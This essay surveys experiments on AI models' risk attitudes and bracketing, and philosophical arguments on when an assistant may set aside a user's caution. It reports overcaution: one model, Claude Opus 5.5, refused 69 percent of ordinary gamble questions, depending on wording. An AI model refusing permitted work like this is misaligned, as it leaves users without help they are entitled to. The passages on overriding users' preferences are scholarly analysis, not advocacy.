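Opus 5 was by far the least stable of the four frontier models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested with small changes to the question. Its certainty equivalent moved by up to 0.95 tokens when they changed which option came first, and by up to 1.46 when they listed all the sure amounts together instead of asking about each separately. Neither change made any difference for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Listing the amounts together had a larger effect than the 1.12-token gap between Opus's choices for itself and for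 a human, so a designer who wants Opus to be suitably careful with a user's money would have to check the question's format as closely as the instruction about whom it serves.

The other three were probably so stable because they calculate each option's average and pick the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily toward that rule, from a certainty equivalent of 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Older models could usually calculate the averages too, but Mikaelson and colleagues found from the written explanations that they more often chose against the averages because of details of the situation. Among answers that followed the average, the share that never engaged with the situation rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6.

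That trend matters for bracketing because an assistant would learn about a person's other risks from the situation. GPT-5.6 and Gemini did become strongly cautious in one realistic scenario, in which a manager chooses a fund for public school teachers' pensions. The safe fund pays a fixed return, and the risky one has an even chance of returning 12 percent or 2 percent a year for a decade. In one reply, with the safe return at 6 percent, Opus 5 acknowledged that the risky fund was better on average but chose the safe one, saying that a shortfall could mean lower pensions for people who could not easily recover.

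This reply considers what else the teachers depend on, which is part of what a broad bracketer should do. It also contains a mistake about pooling. Opus combined the two growth rates as if good and bad years would alternate, although in the scenario the fund does well or badly for the whole ten years. The decade is therefore one large bet, and its years cannot offset one another. (Models' written explanations are also an unreliable guide to what produced their choices, as Mikaelson and colleagues warn.)

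The main comparison leaves out the newer Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused so often. It declined 69 percent of the questions about tokens for a human. Some refusals seemed to depend on wording. In a scenario about the model's own autonomy, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option was.

### Why other tests find different attitudes

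Buchanan and Foster (2026) found in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse. Each model had to choose between investments by producing a single token (a short unit of text), so it could not reason in writing first. The questions also gave each investment's average return and standard deviation, which made the risk as prominent as the return. Either difference might explain the contrast with the near-neutral results above. In the experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues, early OpenAI models were also more cautious when they had to answer without reasoning first.

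Buchanan and Foster also showed that a designer can choose a model's attitude to risk. They retrained an open model toward preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. A company could use this to give a cautious user a cautious assistant. But the method only sets the assistant's attitude to the options in a single decision, and the assistant could still ignore everything the user already has at stake.

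The kind of training a model gets also affects how it handles risk. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on the same gambles. The choices of frontier models built for reasoning correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral chooser. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people, though the gambles were likely to bring out human departures from risk neutrality. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference between models.

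Conversational models were also sensitive to the order of the options, whether the question was framed as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Their choices changed a great deal when they saw a history of past payoffs instead of stated odds, while those of reasoning models changed much less. A travel assistant will often have only a history, such as which of the user's last thirty trips fell through.

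Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated λ from nine models' choices and got values between 0.88 and 1.59, well below the usual human figures. They warn that people may find the bets of a system that maximizes average returns unacceptable.

They also asked models to rate how good or bad different amounts would feel. When models rated each outcome in a separate conversation, they gave strong ratings even to small amounts, and most rated gains more strongly than equal losses. When they rated many outcomes in one list, their ratings were nearly proportional to the money. This resembles the difference between narrow and broad evaluation, but the models were comparing the outcomes with each other and did not add them up.

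The separate ratings would be a poor basis for decisions. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains about four times as strongly as small losses, so an assistant that added up such ratings would favor a bet with a 25 percent chance of winning a small sum and a 75 percent chance of losing the same sum. Marks and Vollberg asked how the model itself would feel, not how a user would, and the models' own choices did not reliably follow the ratings.

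A user who switches from one model to another may take different risks without noticing. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Five of the models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious in drone navigation and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's, so the most and least cautious users may not find a model whose default suits them.

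### Risk-neutral answers without any addition

A risk-neutral model that evaluates each of a hundred of Samuelson's tosses separately makes the same choices as a broad bracketer. Their choices differ when the user's risks are connected.

Suppose she is owed money in euros, and by the time it arrives the exchange rate is equally likely to leave her $1,000 better or worse off than she budgeted. With a λ of 2.25, that risk is worth −625 to her. A contract would pay her $950 if the euro falls and cost her $1,000 if it rises, an average loss of $25. With the contract, she breaks even if the euro rises and loses $50 if it falls, so the risk and the contract together are worth about −56. A broad bracketer signs the contract because −56 is better than −625. A narrow bracketer refuses because it values the contract alone at −650, and a risk-neutral assistant refuses because the contract loses money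 on average.

| Offer | λ = 2.25, narrow bracket | λ = 2.25, broad bracket | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred independent tosses, each to win $200 or lose $100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hundred such bets, all on the same toss | No | No | Yes |
| The euro contract | No | Yes | No |

In the middle row, the user either wins $20,000 or loses $10,000. The broad bracketer values that at −1,250, but the average is +$5,000, so the risk-neutral assistant accepts. Mikaelson and colleagues offered only single gambles against a sure amount, and none of those offers could distinguish the last two columns.

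A risk-neutral assistant can also make a mistake by leaving out some of the consequences. Suppose the user has $80 left after setting aside her rent, and missing the rent would cost her $250 in fees. If she loses Samuelson's toss, she loses $350 in all, so the toss loses her $75 on average. The assistant would refuse the toss if it averaged all the consequences, but accept it if it averaged only the two amounts in the offer.

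Some evidence suggests that models can respond to this kind of information when it is explicit. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a low payoff had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized, and some models were consistently cautious whatever the wording. If the user's assistant knew about the rent and the fee, it might treat the $80 as a limit. But it would still have to connect the rent and the fee, perhaps from a message weeks earlier, with an offer that didn't mention them.

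### Tests of bracketing in AI models

In *Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Wang (2025) repeated Gneezy and Potters's betting experiment with people and with AI agents built on DeepSeek. Both groups showed myopic loss aversion when feedback was frequent.

A risk-neutral chooser would stake everything whether it saw the results every round or every three rounds, because each dollar bet in that experiment gains 17 cents on average. The DeepSeek agents were therefore not maximizing their average winnings. They may have been evaluating rounds separately, or reproducing the result of a well-known experiment described in their training data. Repeating the experiment with a new story and different odds would help distinguish these explanations. The agents were also older than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tested as nearly risk-neutral in 2026.

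Wang also had DeepSeek advise people who were making the bets themselves, and the usual pattern did not hold. People who accepted the advice tended to stick with what they were already doing. Those who rejected it did the opposite of what myopic loss aversion predicts, which Wang attributes to a dislike of algorithms. Participants chose whether to follow the advice, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, the result is a reason to test advice on real users before assuming that a model's broader bracketing will carry over to them.

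Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic psychology questions to twelve models from 2023 and 2024. They illustrate the method with a pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, she receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

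Once she adds the gift to the outcomes, both choices are between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second, which shows that they don't count the gift when they choose.

Six of the questions concerned preferences, including one on narrow framing. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, the small Claude 3 Haiku gave it to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. In other model families, larger or more advanced models also tended to answer more like people. These totals don't separate narrow framing from the other preference questions, but they suggest that greater capability alone did not make those models combine outcomes as expected utility theory requires.

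The models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study changed in the other direction, toward the average. Ge and colleagues' results may explain this, since heavy training in mathematical reasoning became common only after most of Bini's models came out. A short instruction to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility also made Bini's models modestly more rational, but such an instruction doesn't specify which of the user's risks to include in the calculation.

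Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested several models for the realization effect, which Alex Imas found in people. People take more risk after a loss on paper, which the next bet could still cancel, and less after a loss they have already paid. They described gains and losses to the models and asked how much each would wager next, up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The descriptions affected the wagers, but not in the human pattern. The models wagered more after larger losses that had already been paid.

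The researchers then looked inside one small open model, Gemma 3 4B. Its internal activity distinguished settled losses and gains from those still on paper, including in new examples. But when they artificially strengthened that signal, the typical wager did not change. The model represented whether a loss was final but did not use this information to set its bets, at least not through the signal they found. An assistant that used a model like this to predict how its user would react to a cancellation fee could get even the direction of the reaction wrong.

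### A test with a year of one user's decisions

None of these experiments has a model manage many different risks for the same user, as a personal assistant would. Researchers could test this by simulating a user with a known income, savings and λ, and sending the model a year of her requests. Most would be ordinary purchases and bookings, with a few test decisions among them.

The test would repeat the same offer in different circumstances, as Ellis and Freeman did with people. The model might first see the euro contract when the user has no income in euros, and it should refuse because the contract would only add a risk. Months later, after booking her a job in Paris, it would see the same contract and should accept. A narrow bracketer and a risk-neutral chooser would refuse both times. Another pair of decisions could offer Samuelson's toss once when she has plenty of savings and once the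 day before her rent is due.

The researchers could then vary how much help the model gets. In the first version it would have to find the Paris job in its own records, in the second the job would appear beside the offer, and in the third the model would see the combined outcomes. If it failed only in the first version, its problem would be memory. If it failed in the first two versions but not the third, it would resemble the people in Webb and Shu's experiments.

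Running the same year for users with a λ of 1, 2.25 or 4 would show whether the model adapts to the person. Some models might not, since GPT-5.6 gave identical answers for every beneficiary. The numbers and stories should be new, so that the model can't recall them from published experiments. Each year should be run many times with the wording and order varied.

A better test would score the model on the certainty equivalent of the year's total, calculated with the user's own λ, and on how often its choices add up to a dominated combination. It would not use average profit, because a risk-neutral model would score highest by definition. The certainty equivalent assumes that the user cares about the yearly total, which real users would have to confirm.

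Finally, the simulated user could complain after every loss in some years and stay silent in others. If the model went back to buying refundable tickets after two complaints, even though the odds and her savings had not changed, it would have adopted the narrow bracketing reflected in her complaints.

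## Philosophical arguments that a life of many risks calls for risk neutrality

Scoring an assistant on the year's total makes sense only if that total ought to guide the user's choices. Several philosophers have argued that it should, and that the relevant total covers her whole life. The argument has four steps:

1. Each risky choice a person makes is one of very many.
2. A rational person lets her attitude to the whole course of action guide each choice within it.
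3. Over the whole course, always taking the option with the higher average will almost certainly leave her with more than always playing safe. Unless she is extraordinarily cautious, she therefore prefers it.
4. So she should take the option with the higher average nearly every time, as a risk-neutral person would.

An older version of the argument relied on the law of large numbers alone. As a series of independent choices grows without limit, the chance that risk-neutral choices do best approaches certainty. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reports a general consensus that this version fails, partly because nobody makes infinitely many choices. The version above needs only a finite series, because it is based on the person's own preferences about the series as a whole.

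### Caution that fades as the series grows

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, aims the argument at theories that allow more caution than expected utility theory does. The main target is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. In this theory, a person starts with the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of her chance of doing at least that well. If r is the probability itself, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious person squares the probability, so an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. If each dollar matters equally to her, Samuelson's toss is worth

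−100 + (1/2)² × 300 = −25

and she refuses it. Three tosses can total −$300, $0, $300 or $600, and together they are worth

−300 + 300 × [(7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)²] ≈ +9

so she accepts them.

Squaring the probability has a simple interpretation. It gives the average result of playing the gamble twice and keeping the worse outcome. That falls short of the true average by an amount that depends on the spread, and over many independent bets the spread grows more slowly than the average. A hundred tosses are worth about $4,155 to her, compared with an average of $5,000. (Thoma gives a slightly lower figure, $4,004.56.)

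The theory therefore seems to justify both of the colleague's answers, which Samuelson's theorem does not allow under expected utility. But Thoma points out that people face small risks all the time, so no one faces the single toss in isolation. If this woman plans for all of her small risks together, she accepts each one and behaves almost like someone who maximizes expected utility, which for small sums is close to risk neutrality. The result is secure for many copies of the same bet, but Thoma only speculates that it holds for the mixture of bets in a real life.

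### Keeping to a plan and framing a choice

The argument depends on an assumption about how people choose over time. Suppose the colleague is offered the toss once a day for a hundred days. A "resolute" chooser picks the plan he likes best at the start and carries it out, even on days when he would rather refuse. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what he will do later and works back from the last day, so he refuses every toss. He would pay up to $4,155 to be forced to accept them all, which a resolute chooser would do without paying.

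Thoma assumes resolute choice, partly because many defenders of alternatives to expected utility theory accept it. People also seem to manage something like it with long-term investments.

The other assumption concerns framing. According to the philosopher James Joyce, a decision based on a simplified picture is rational only if the person has good reason to think she would decide the same way if she considered everything relevant. Thoma extends this requirement to all the choices she will face later. In one of Thoma's examples, a commuter can cycle, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be early or late. If the stakes match Samuelson's toss, a commuter who squares her probabilities cycles when she plans two days at a time and takes the train when she plans three. She also switches to the train if she plans two days of travel together with two equally risky lunches, although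 the lunches don't affect the train.

A defender of Buchak's theory could drop either assumption, letting the commuter plan over any period she likes or letting her keep to her plans only when she wants to. But then the same function r is consistent with accepting every toss, refusing every toss or anything in between, so it gives her little guidance and no longer describes a stable degree of caution. If the defender keeps both assumptions, the theory gives nearly the same advice about small risks as expected utility theory, and cannot justify the refusals that made it attractive. Thoma thinks that any theory that makes sense of the colleague's answers faces this dilemma.

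One reply is that people may have stable habits of framing, as Ellis and Freeman's experiments suggest. An observer who knew r and a person's habit could predict that person's choices, but this would not show that the habit is rational.

### How long the series must be

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, mostly does not challenge resolute choice but rejects the third step, the claim that cautious people agree with risk-neutral ones in nearly all practical cases. Wilkinson proves that they agree if the series of bets is long enough, but the required length depends on the bet and on how cautious the person is.

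For someone who squares her probabilities, the number of repetitions needed is roughly a third of (spread ÷ average advantage)². A bet whose average advantage is small relative to its spread therefore needs a very large number of repetitions. The last row of the table is Wilkinson's example, in which a donor can pay for one certain cure or support a campaign that will probably achieve nothing.

| Riskier option | Average advantage over the safe option | Standard deviation | Repetitions before she accepts |
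|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson's toss | $50 | $150 | 3 |
| A non-refundable ticket | $20 | $90 | 5 |
| Even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | $5 | $105 | 141 |
| 1 percent chance of curing 101 people of blindness, instead of curing one for certain | 0.01 people | 10 people | about 320,000 |

Wilkinson gives the last number as 11, which must be a mistake. Eleven attempts have a 90 percent chance of curing nobody, and the donor values them at about 1.1 cures, while the alternative is 11 certain cures. The corrected figure of 320,000 helps Wilkinson's case, because no donor makes that many such decisions. Under expected utility theory, the disagreement can also last for many repetitions. A donor whose utility is the square root of the number of people cured needs more than 2,540 repetitions, and one with logarithmic utility needs about 5,060.

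In some cases, no number of risks is enough to justify risk neutrality. If two options have the same average payoff, for example, a cautious person always prefers the safer one. Wilkinson's theorem about expected utility also excludes people with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), but it is still too strong. Someone with the utility function −e^(−0.005x) − e^(−0.01x) becomes less cautious as she gets richer, which the theorem allows. But she refuses Samuelson's toss at every level of wealth, so by Samuelson's theorem she refuses any number of tosses. Wilkinson's theorem needs a limit on how steeply utility can fall as losses grow.

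A critic could still object that Buchak's theory fails to support caution in the everyday cases that motivated it. Wilkinson answers that it can if people are more risk-averse than their single choices suggest, and that the required attitudes are not very extreme. That answer holds for the donor, because squaring probabilities is enough, but not for Samuelson's toss. To refuse a hundred tosses, a person would have to raise probabilities to a power above 1,000, which amounts to judging a gamble by the worst of more than 1,000 plays. Someone that averse to risk would also refuse an even chance of losing one dollar or winning all the money in the world.

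### A life with one very large decision

These calculations use tosses of equal size, but a person's choices differ in size. Suppose a woman who squares her probabilities expects to face a hundred of Samuelson's tosses and one decision a hundred times larger, perhaps about a business, that gives her an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $10,000.

On its own, the large gamble is worth −$2,500 to her. If she considers it together with the hundred tosses and keeps to the best plan, it still lowers the total value from about $4,155 to about $2,077. So she accepts every small toss and refuses the large gamble. She would need about 3,500 small tosses for the large gamble to become acceptable.

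A person with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 who adds all the gambles together reaches a different answer. The expected $5,000 from the small tosses would cover half of the large loss, so accepting the large gamble raises the total value from about +5,000 to +6,875. But with the same odds and the same two-to-one ratio of gain to loss, she too refuses once the possible loss exceeds about $25,000.

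Wilkinson proves that a person who faces enough other risky choices will favor the option with the higher average, even in a decision she faces only once. But for any fixed number of other choices, a large enough decision will still be an exception. Thoma claims near risk neutrality only for small stakes, and concludes from this that Buchak's theory offers no real alternative. Wilkinson replies that a choice of career, or a political leader's decision about war, may matter more than all the small choices on which the theories agree.

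The large decision does not weaken the case for accepting the small bets. If the woman who squares her probabilities has to take the $20,000 gamble anyway, one extra toss is worth +$12.50 to her instead of −$25. When she compares two plays of the gamble and toss together, half the time the large gamble determines which play is worse, and the toss then counts at its full average. An assistant could therefore use the long-run argument for plane tickets but not for a pension or a house. Most of an assistant's decisions are small, but most of the money at risk may be in the large ones.

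### The tragedy of the risk averse

*The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* (Stefánsson 2020) begins with a puzzle. It seems reasonable to refuse one of Samuelson's tosses but accept a hundred. It also seems that a rational person should consider everything that bears on her choice, including the tosses she expects later. Together, these claims suggest that she should accept the toss in front of her, even though refusing it seemed reasonable.

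Stefánsson answers that the person facing the tosses can choose only for her present self. She may hope or intend to accept tomorrow's toss, but tomorrow she will be free to refuse it. The hundred tosses are therefore like a game among a hundred players who cannot make binding agreements. The last player faces a single toss and refuses it. The player before her expects this and refuses too, and so on back to the first, although all hundred would have preferred that everyone accept. Stefánsson compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each act sensibly ruin the pasture they share.

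She may regret the total, but Stefánsson thinks this doesn't make her irrational, because she never chose against her preference at the time. Resolute choice would require her to do that. Stefánsson also argues that anyone who recommends resolute choice should recommend cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Few people accept that recommendation. A defender of resolute choice could answer that keeping one's own plan is easier to justify than trusting a stranger, but Stefánsson thinks this difference is irrelevant, since today's self cannot control tomorrow's either.

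Thoma argues that when the series has no known end, which is the more realistic case, even a sophisticated chooser will accept the bet if she thinks it likely enough that she will face it several more times and expects to accept it then. If she expects to refuse later, today's toss is effectively a single bet, and she should refuse it too. An uncertain ending therefore makes it possible for her to accept every time, though refusing every time is just as stable.

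Stefánsson describes two solutions. The person could turn the series into one choice made in advance, or remove her later option to refuse. Lawmakers in many countries have similarly barred themselves from interfering with interest rates. An assistant that asks her once about the whole year offers her the single choice, but if she can cancel before each booking, she still has the option to refuse later.

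For cases where someone does manage to treat a series as a bundle, Stefánsson sets conditions in the paper on longtermism:

- The outcomes must be independent enough.
- Each possible loss must be small compared with the total that the person expects.
- If a choice turns out to be harmful, she must be able to stop it, and must expect to do so.
- No loss may prevent her from taking or enjoying the later gambles.

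The twenty plane tickets meet these conditions. The $20,000 gamble doesn't, because its possible loss of $10,000 equals the bundle's average total. Stefánsson admits he has no good rule for how many gambles to bundle, or which ones.

### Risks that need no plan

Stefánsson has another argument that doesn't require anyone to keep to a plan. In the example, a planner who squares probabilities considers a gamble with an even chance of gaining two units of wellbeing or losing one. On its own, the gamble is worth −0.25, so the planner would decline it. But the future is uncertain whatever the planner does, with total wellbeing averaging 100 and ranging from −5 to 205. The planner values that future at 62.03 without the gamble and 62.27 with it, so accepting is better. The other risks don't have to come from choices, so the result doesn't depend on what anyone decides later.

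The background-risk theorem of Mu and colleagues gives a more general version of this point for small bets. They also cite a survey of an American bank's clients, who had a median wealth above $10 million. In the survey, 71 percent refused a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Ordinary movements in their investments would probably have been much larger than the bet, so the clients who refused were almost certainly ignoring those movements when they decided.

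The theorem is less useful for large decisions. Accepting the $20,000 gamble becomes the dominant choice only if the person's other wealth has a standard deviation of at least about $29,400, assuming a Laplace distribution. Tarsney also finds that an option needs much more background uncertainty to become dominant when its higher average depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. A person can therefore accept Samuelson's toss on these grounds and still refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of a fortune.

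### Ignoring risk in moral choices

*Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* (Zhao 2021) applies the long-run argument to decisions about other people's lives. In one example, a city official can either save exactly 400 of 1,000 people with a deadly disease or take an even chance of saving all or none of them. Many people would choose the safe option. But if a hundred officials faced independent cases like this, the risky option would save more people on average, and there is only about a 2.8 percent chance that it would do no better than the safe one.

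Zhao accepts that this probability alone does not settle the question, because cautious people give extra weight to unlikely bad outcomes. The argument therefore relies on what a cautious person would prefer for the whole series of choices. It uses work by Ross and others on adding risks, and it does not apply to anyone whose utility falls exponentially or faster as losses grow. The choices must also be independent, and none may have stakes that dominate the rest.

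Zhao offers two ways to get from the series to a single choice, resolute choice and a form of rule consequentialism. The latter tells each person to follow the rule that would give the best prospect if everyone followed it. The two differ in Zhao's example of a game show, where a contestant playing for charity has won $50,000 and can keep it or give it up for a 10 percent chance of $1 million. She will probably never face such a choice again, and the stakes may be larger than all her other donations combined, so resolute choice gives her little reason to gamble. But there may be many contestants. If they square probabilities when weighing risks and their results are independent, they should all prefer a rule of gambling once there are at least 11 of them.

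The same test applies to unequal moral decisions. Suppose an official who squares probabilities faces a hundred avalanches and one epidemic. In each avalanche, the official can either save four people for certain or take an even chance of saving ten. The epidemic is the disease case above. The best plan is to take the risk in every avalanche and choose the safe option in the epidemic. That plan is worth about 872 lives, compared with 736 for taking the risk every time. Zhao concedes that such exceptions exist, and that resolute choice may also allow caution in someone near the end of life who has few decisions left.

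The rule consequentialist rationale doesn't apply to a personal assistant, because other users' gains don't make up for the traveler's losses. Only resolute choice could justify risk neutrality with her own money. Zhao also excludes choices that break moral constraints, including limits on actively imposing risks on people. An assistant that took bets its user would refuse might well fall under that exception.

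### Whether the total is what she cares about

All of these arguments show that judging the total usually leaves a person with more. They show that the broad bracket is her own standpoint only if the total is what she cares about, and they mostly assume that it is. Thoma's argument applies to someone who already wants the series of a hundred tosses, and it assumes that she would still want it after considering all her other choices. A person who refused both the single toss and the series would have no conflict to resolve.

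Joyce's standard, that she should decide as she would with everything relevant in view, doesn't settle the question, because what is relevant depends on what she values. If she minds each cancelled trip in itself, a complete description of her year includes twenty chances of that disappointment, which a sum of money leaves out. She might still choose the cheap tickets, but she would be weighing $400 against the disappointments.

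Zhao comes closest to arguing that the wider view is the person's own. Zhao suggests that someone who won't exercise today, though her future health depends on it, isn't treating her future self as herself, and that a person who ignores her long-term preferences likewise fails to see herself as one agent over time. That is a good reason to give those preferences some weight, but a person can care about her whole life and still think that some losses matter when they happen. Stefánsson treats what she prefers at the moment of choice as decisive, and the tragedy he describes depends on his doing so.

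The argument from background risk assumes less. It counts only risks that she already carries, so it creates no conflict between an earlier plan and a later preference. But it still assumes that she cares only about how much wealth she ends up with. This seems right for many household purchases, since $20 saved on a ticket in March can pay for dinner in June, but it seems wrong for a trip to see a dying parent.

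At one lunch, Samuelson's colleague turned down a single coin-toss bet but said he would accept a hundred of them. If the tosses kept coming one at a time, he couldn't act on both answers. Only he could say whether he cared more about the final sum or about each loss, and which answer he should give up depends on that.

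## When an assistant may set aside a person's choice-by-choice caution

Samuelson could have asked his colleague which of his two answers he wanted to keep, but an assistant often has to act before anyone has asked its user anything. Its designer must therefore decide in advance how much the user's caution about single choices should count, and that depends first on whom the assistant acts for.

### The user's standpoint and the designer's

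Suppose a computerized rescue center can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it is equally likely to save three people or nobody. Going to the second would save 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many people would choose the first after careful thought, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

Compared with the certain rescue, the gamble saves either two more people or one fewer, which makes it Samuelson's toss with a life in place of each $100. If a designer decides a hundred independent emergencies at once, always gambling saves 150 people on average, while always choosing the certain rescue saves 100. The chance that always gambling saves fewer than 100 is 0.04 percent.

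In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while a car with two passengers comes up in the next lane. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3 percent chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes carries a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills both passengers. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 instead of 0.003), but a careful driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that staying kills fewer than 250 is about 0.1 percent, and the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7 percent.

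These totals are why Thoma wants a designer's or regulator's machine to be risk-neutral, while one acting for an individual may be cautious or let its user set the level of caution. The designer or regulator can consistently differ from the individual because they face different problems, but one machine cannot follow both standpoints when they require different actions.

The designer's near-certainty depends on how favorable the gamble is. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving the three is only 34 percent, so each gamble saves 1.02 lives on average. Over a hundred such emergencies, always gambling would have about a 46 percent chance of saving an average of fewer than one person per emergency. A designer would have to control roughly 27,000 emergencies to bring that chance down to 1 percent.

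Thoma grants in a footnote that when an individual faces some risky decision very often, the same reasoning may call for risk neutrality from that person's own standpoint. The rescue and driving cases are exceptions only because each is rare and serious for the person involved. The footnote matters more for a personal assistant than either case, because a traveler who buys twenty tickets a year is in the position it describes. The assistant may therefore have reason, for her sake alone, to buy the cheap ones.

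Automation could make this position more common. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that risk aversion makes less sense when AI agents turn rare choices into routine ones.

For choices that stay rare, Thoma sees drawbacks both in following each person's caution and in setting it aside. It seems unfair to blame a car's owner for a maneuver that makes sense only across a whole fleet. The owner may also have to live with the memory of the crash, and reasonable people disagree about risk, which is a reason to let each decide for herself. But designers settle thousands of cases at once, and designing for each owner's caution would require them to ignore deaths they can foresee. Designing from their own standpoint, however, gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make.

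The case for taking the user's standpoint is stronger when the assistant handles only her money, because no one else's life is at risk if she pays too much for tickets.

### A bet that is good for a million users in total

Suppose a company's assistant can take one independent bet for each of a million users, with an even chance of gaining $8,000 or losing $5,000. The users gain about $1.5 billion in total, and the total will almost certainly fall within $20 million of that figure. About half a million of them lose $5,000. To a user with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, the bet is worth

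0.5 × 8,000 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 5,000 = −1,625

and she would refuse it. A company that kept a tenth of the winners' gains would collect about $400 million, so it would have a strong motive to judge the bets by their total.

As with the hundred users who each took one toss, the near-certain total helps them only if they share it. Otherwise, each user still has an even chance of losing $5,000.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains that a planner can either work out what a gamble is worth to each person and then add those values, or add up everyone's results first and then allow for risk in the total. Suppose every user squares probabilities, as Buchak's typical cautious person does. By the first method, the bet is worth −$1,750 to each user, or −$1.75 billion for the million. If the company adds the results first and applies the same caution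 to the total, the bets are worth nearly +$1.5 billion.

Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires starting with each person. In one example, two people with the same cautious attitude could receive either of two pairs of gambles. Whatever happens, their combined winnings would be the same under either pair, so a planner who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer one. Yet both people prefer the same pair, and a planner who chose the other could hardly justify that choice to them by pointing out that the totals are equal.

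The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that a planner has to justify only the degree of caution used, and may then apply it to the total. Mogensen finds this unconvincing when everyone affected would prefer the other option.

Adding across people is easier to defend in the rescue case. Suppose there are four victims, one at the first accident and three at the second. Someone equally likely to be any of the four has a 25 percent chance of survival if the team goes to the first accident and a 37.5 percent chance if it goes to the second. The rescue center can therefore justify its gamble to each of them before they know where they will be. The company has no such argument, because having many other users doesn't improve any one user's bet.

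### Correcting a mistake or changing what she wants

Even an assistant that acts for one user might set aside her caution for her own sake. The woman who made separate choices about two coin tosses ended up $49 worse off either way. If money was all she cared about, her choices defeated her own aim.

Economists sometimes call help of this kind "means paternalism", because it overrides a person's choice of means but not her ends. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, sets two conditions for it. The helper must know what the person's ends are, and must have a better way to reach them than the one she chose. If her own choice would serve her ends equally well, overriding it doesn't help her.

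The woman who lost $49 meets both conditions if she cares only about money. Most cases of narrow bracketing are less clear-cut, and some economists have proposed a more general correction. They fit prospect theory to a person's choices, keep the part that measures how much she values each outcome, and discard her loss aversion and her distorted weighting of probabilities. They then recommend the option with the highest average value. Thoma calls this "CPT debiasing", after cumulative prospect theory.

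Debiasing goes further than broad bracketing because it also discards the extra weight she gives to losses. An assistant that considers ten coin tosses together, each winning $120 or losing $100, still refuses them if it weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, as she does (λ = 2.25). If it drops that extra weight, and she values each dollar equally, it accepts them.

Thoma doubts that anyone can tell from choices alone whether λ is a bias. Two people may make the same choices even though one cares only about money and the other also cares about not making a loss. Discarding λ might correct the first person's choices, but it would override something the second person values. To tell them apart, a helper would need to know more about their psychology than their choices reveal.

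Thoma argues that even if λ were not part of her ends, debiasing would impose one of the acceptable ways to pursue them. The Cookie Monster values every cookie equally, yet prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, values cookies the same way but takes the gamble. Neither is irrational, and both can satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. A helper who chooses the gamble for the Cookie Monster replaces his attitude to risk with his cousin's.

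Thoma prefers a smaller correction. If the person's choices violate expected utility theory, the helper should find the version of the theory that fits them most closely, including any caution they express. This is more respectful than debiasing, but it could work badly for the traveler. If the assistant has seen only her refusals of single cheap tickets, a close fit might be constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which she would refuse all twenty as well. If it has also seen her accept the yearly plan, there may be no version of the theory that fits both choices well. The smallest correction therefore depends on which of her choices the assistant has seen.

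### Doubts about a hidden true preference

The economist Robert Sugden objects to the idea that a consistent preference lies behind a person's inconsistent choices. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes him as rejecting a model in which each person has an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that distorts its wishes. On that model, the traveler already has a settled view of her year of travel, and the assistant only has to uncover it.

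Thoma agrees that this is implausible as a description of people's minds. The alternative is to ask what the person would want if she were better informed and reasoned perfectly, but that may not be what she wants now. Someone who knew everything might lose all interest in reading, but that has no bearing on whether to give him books today. Thoma thinks the hypothetical preference has authority only if the person could reach it by sound reasoning from what she already cares about.

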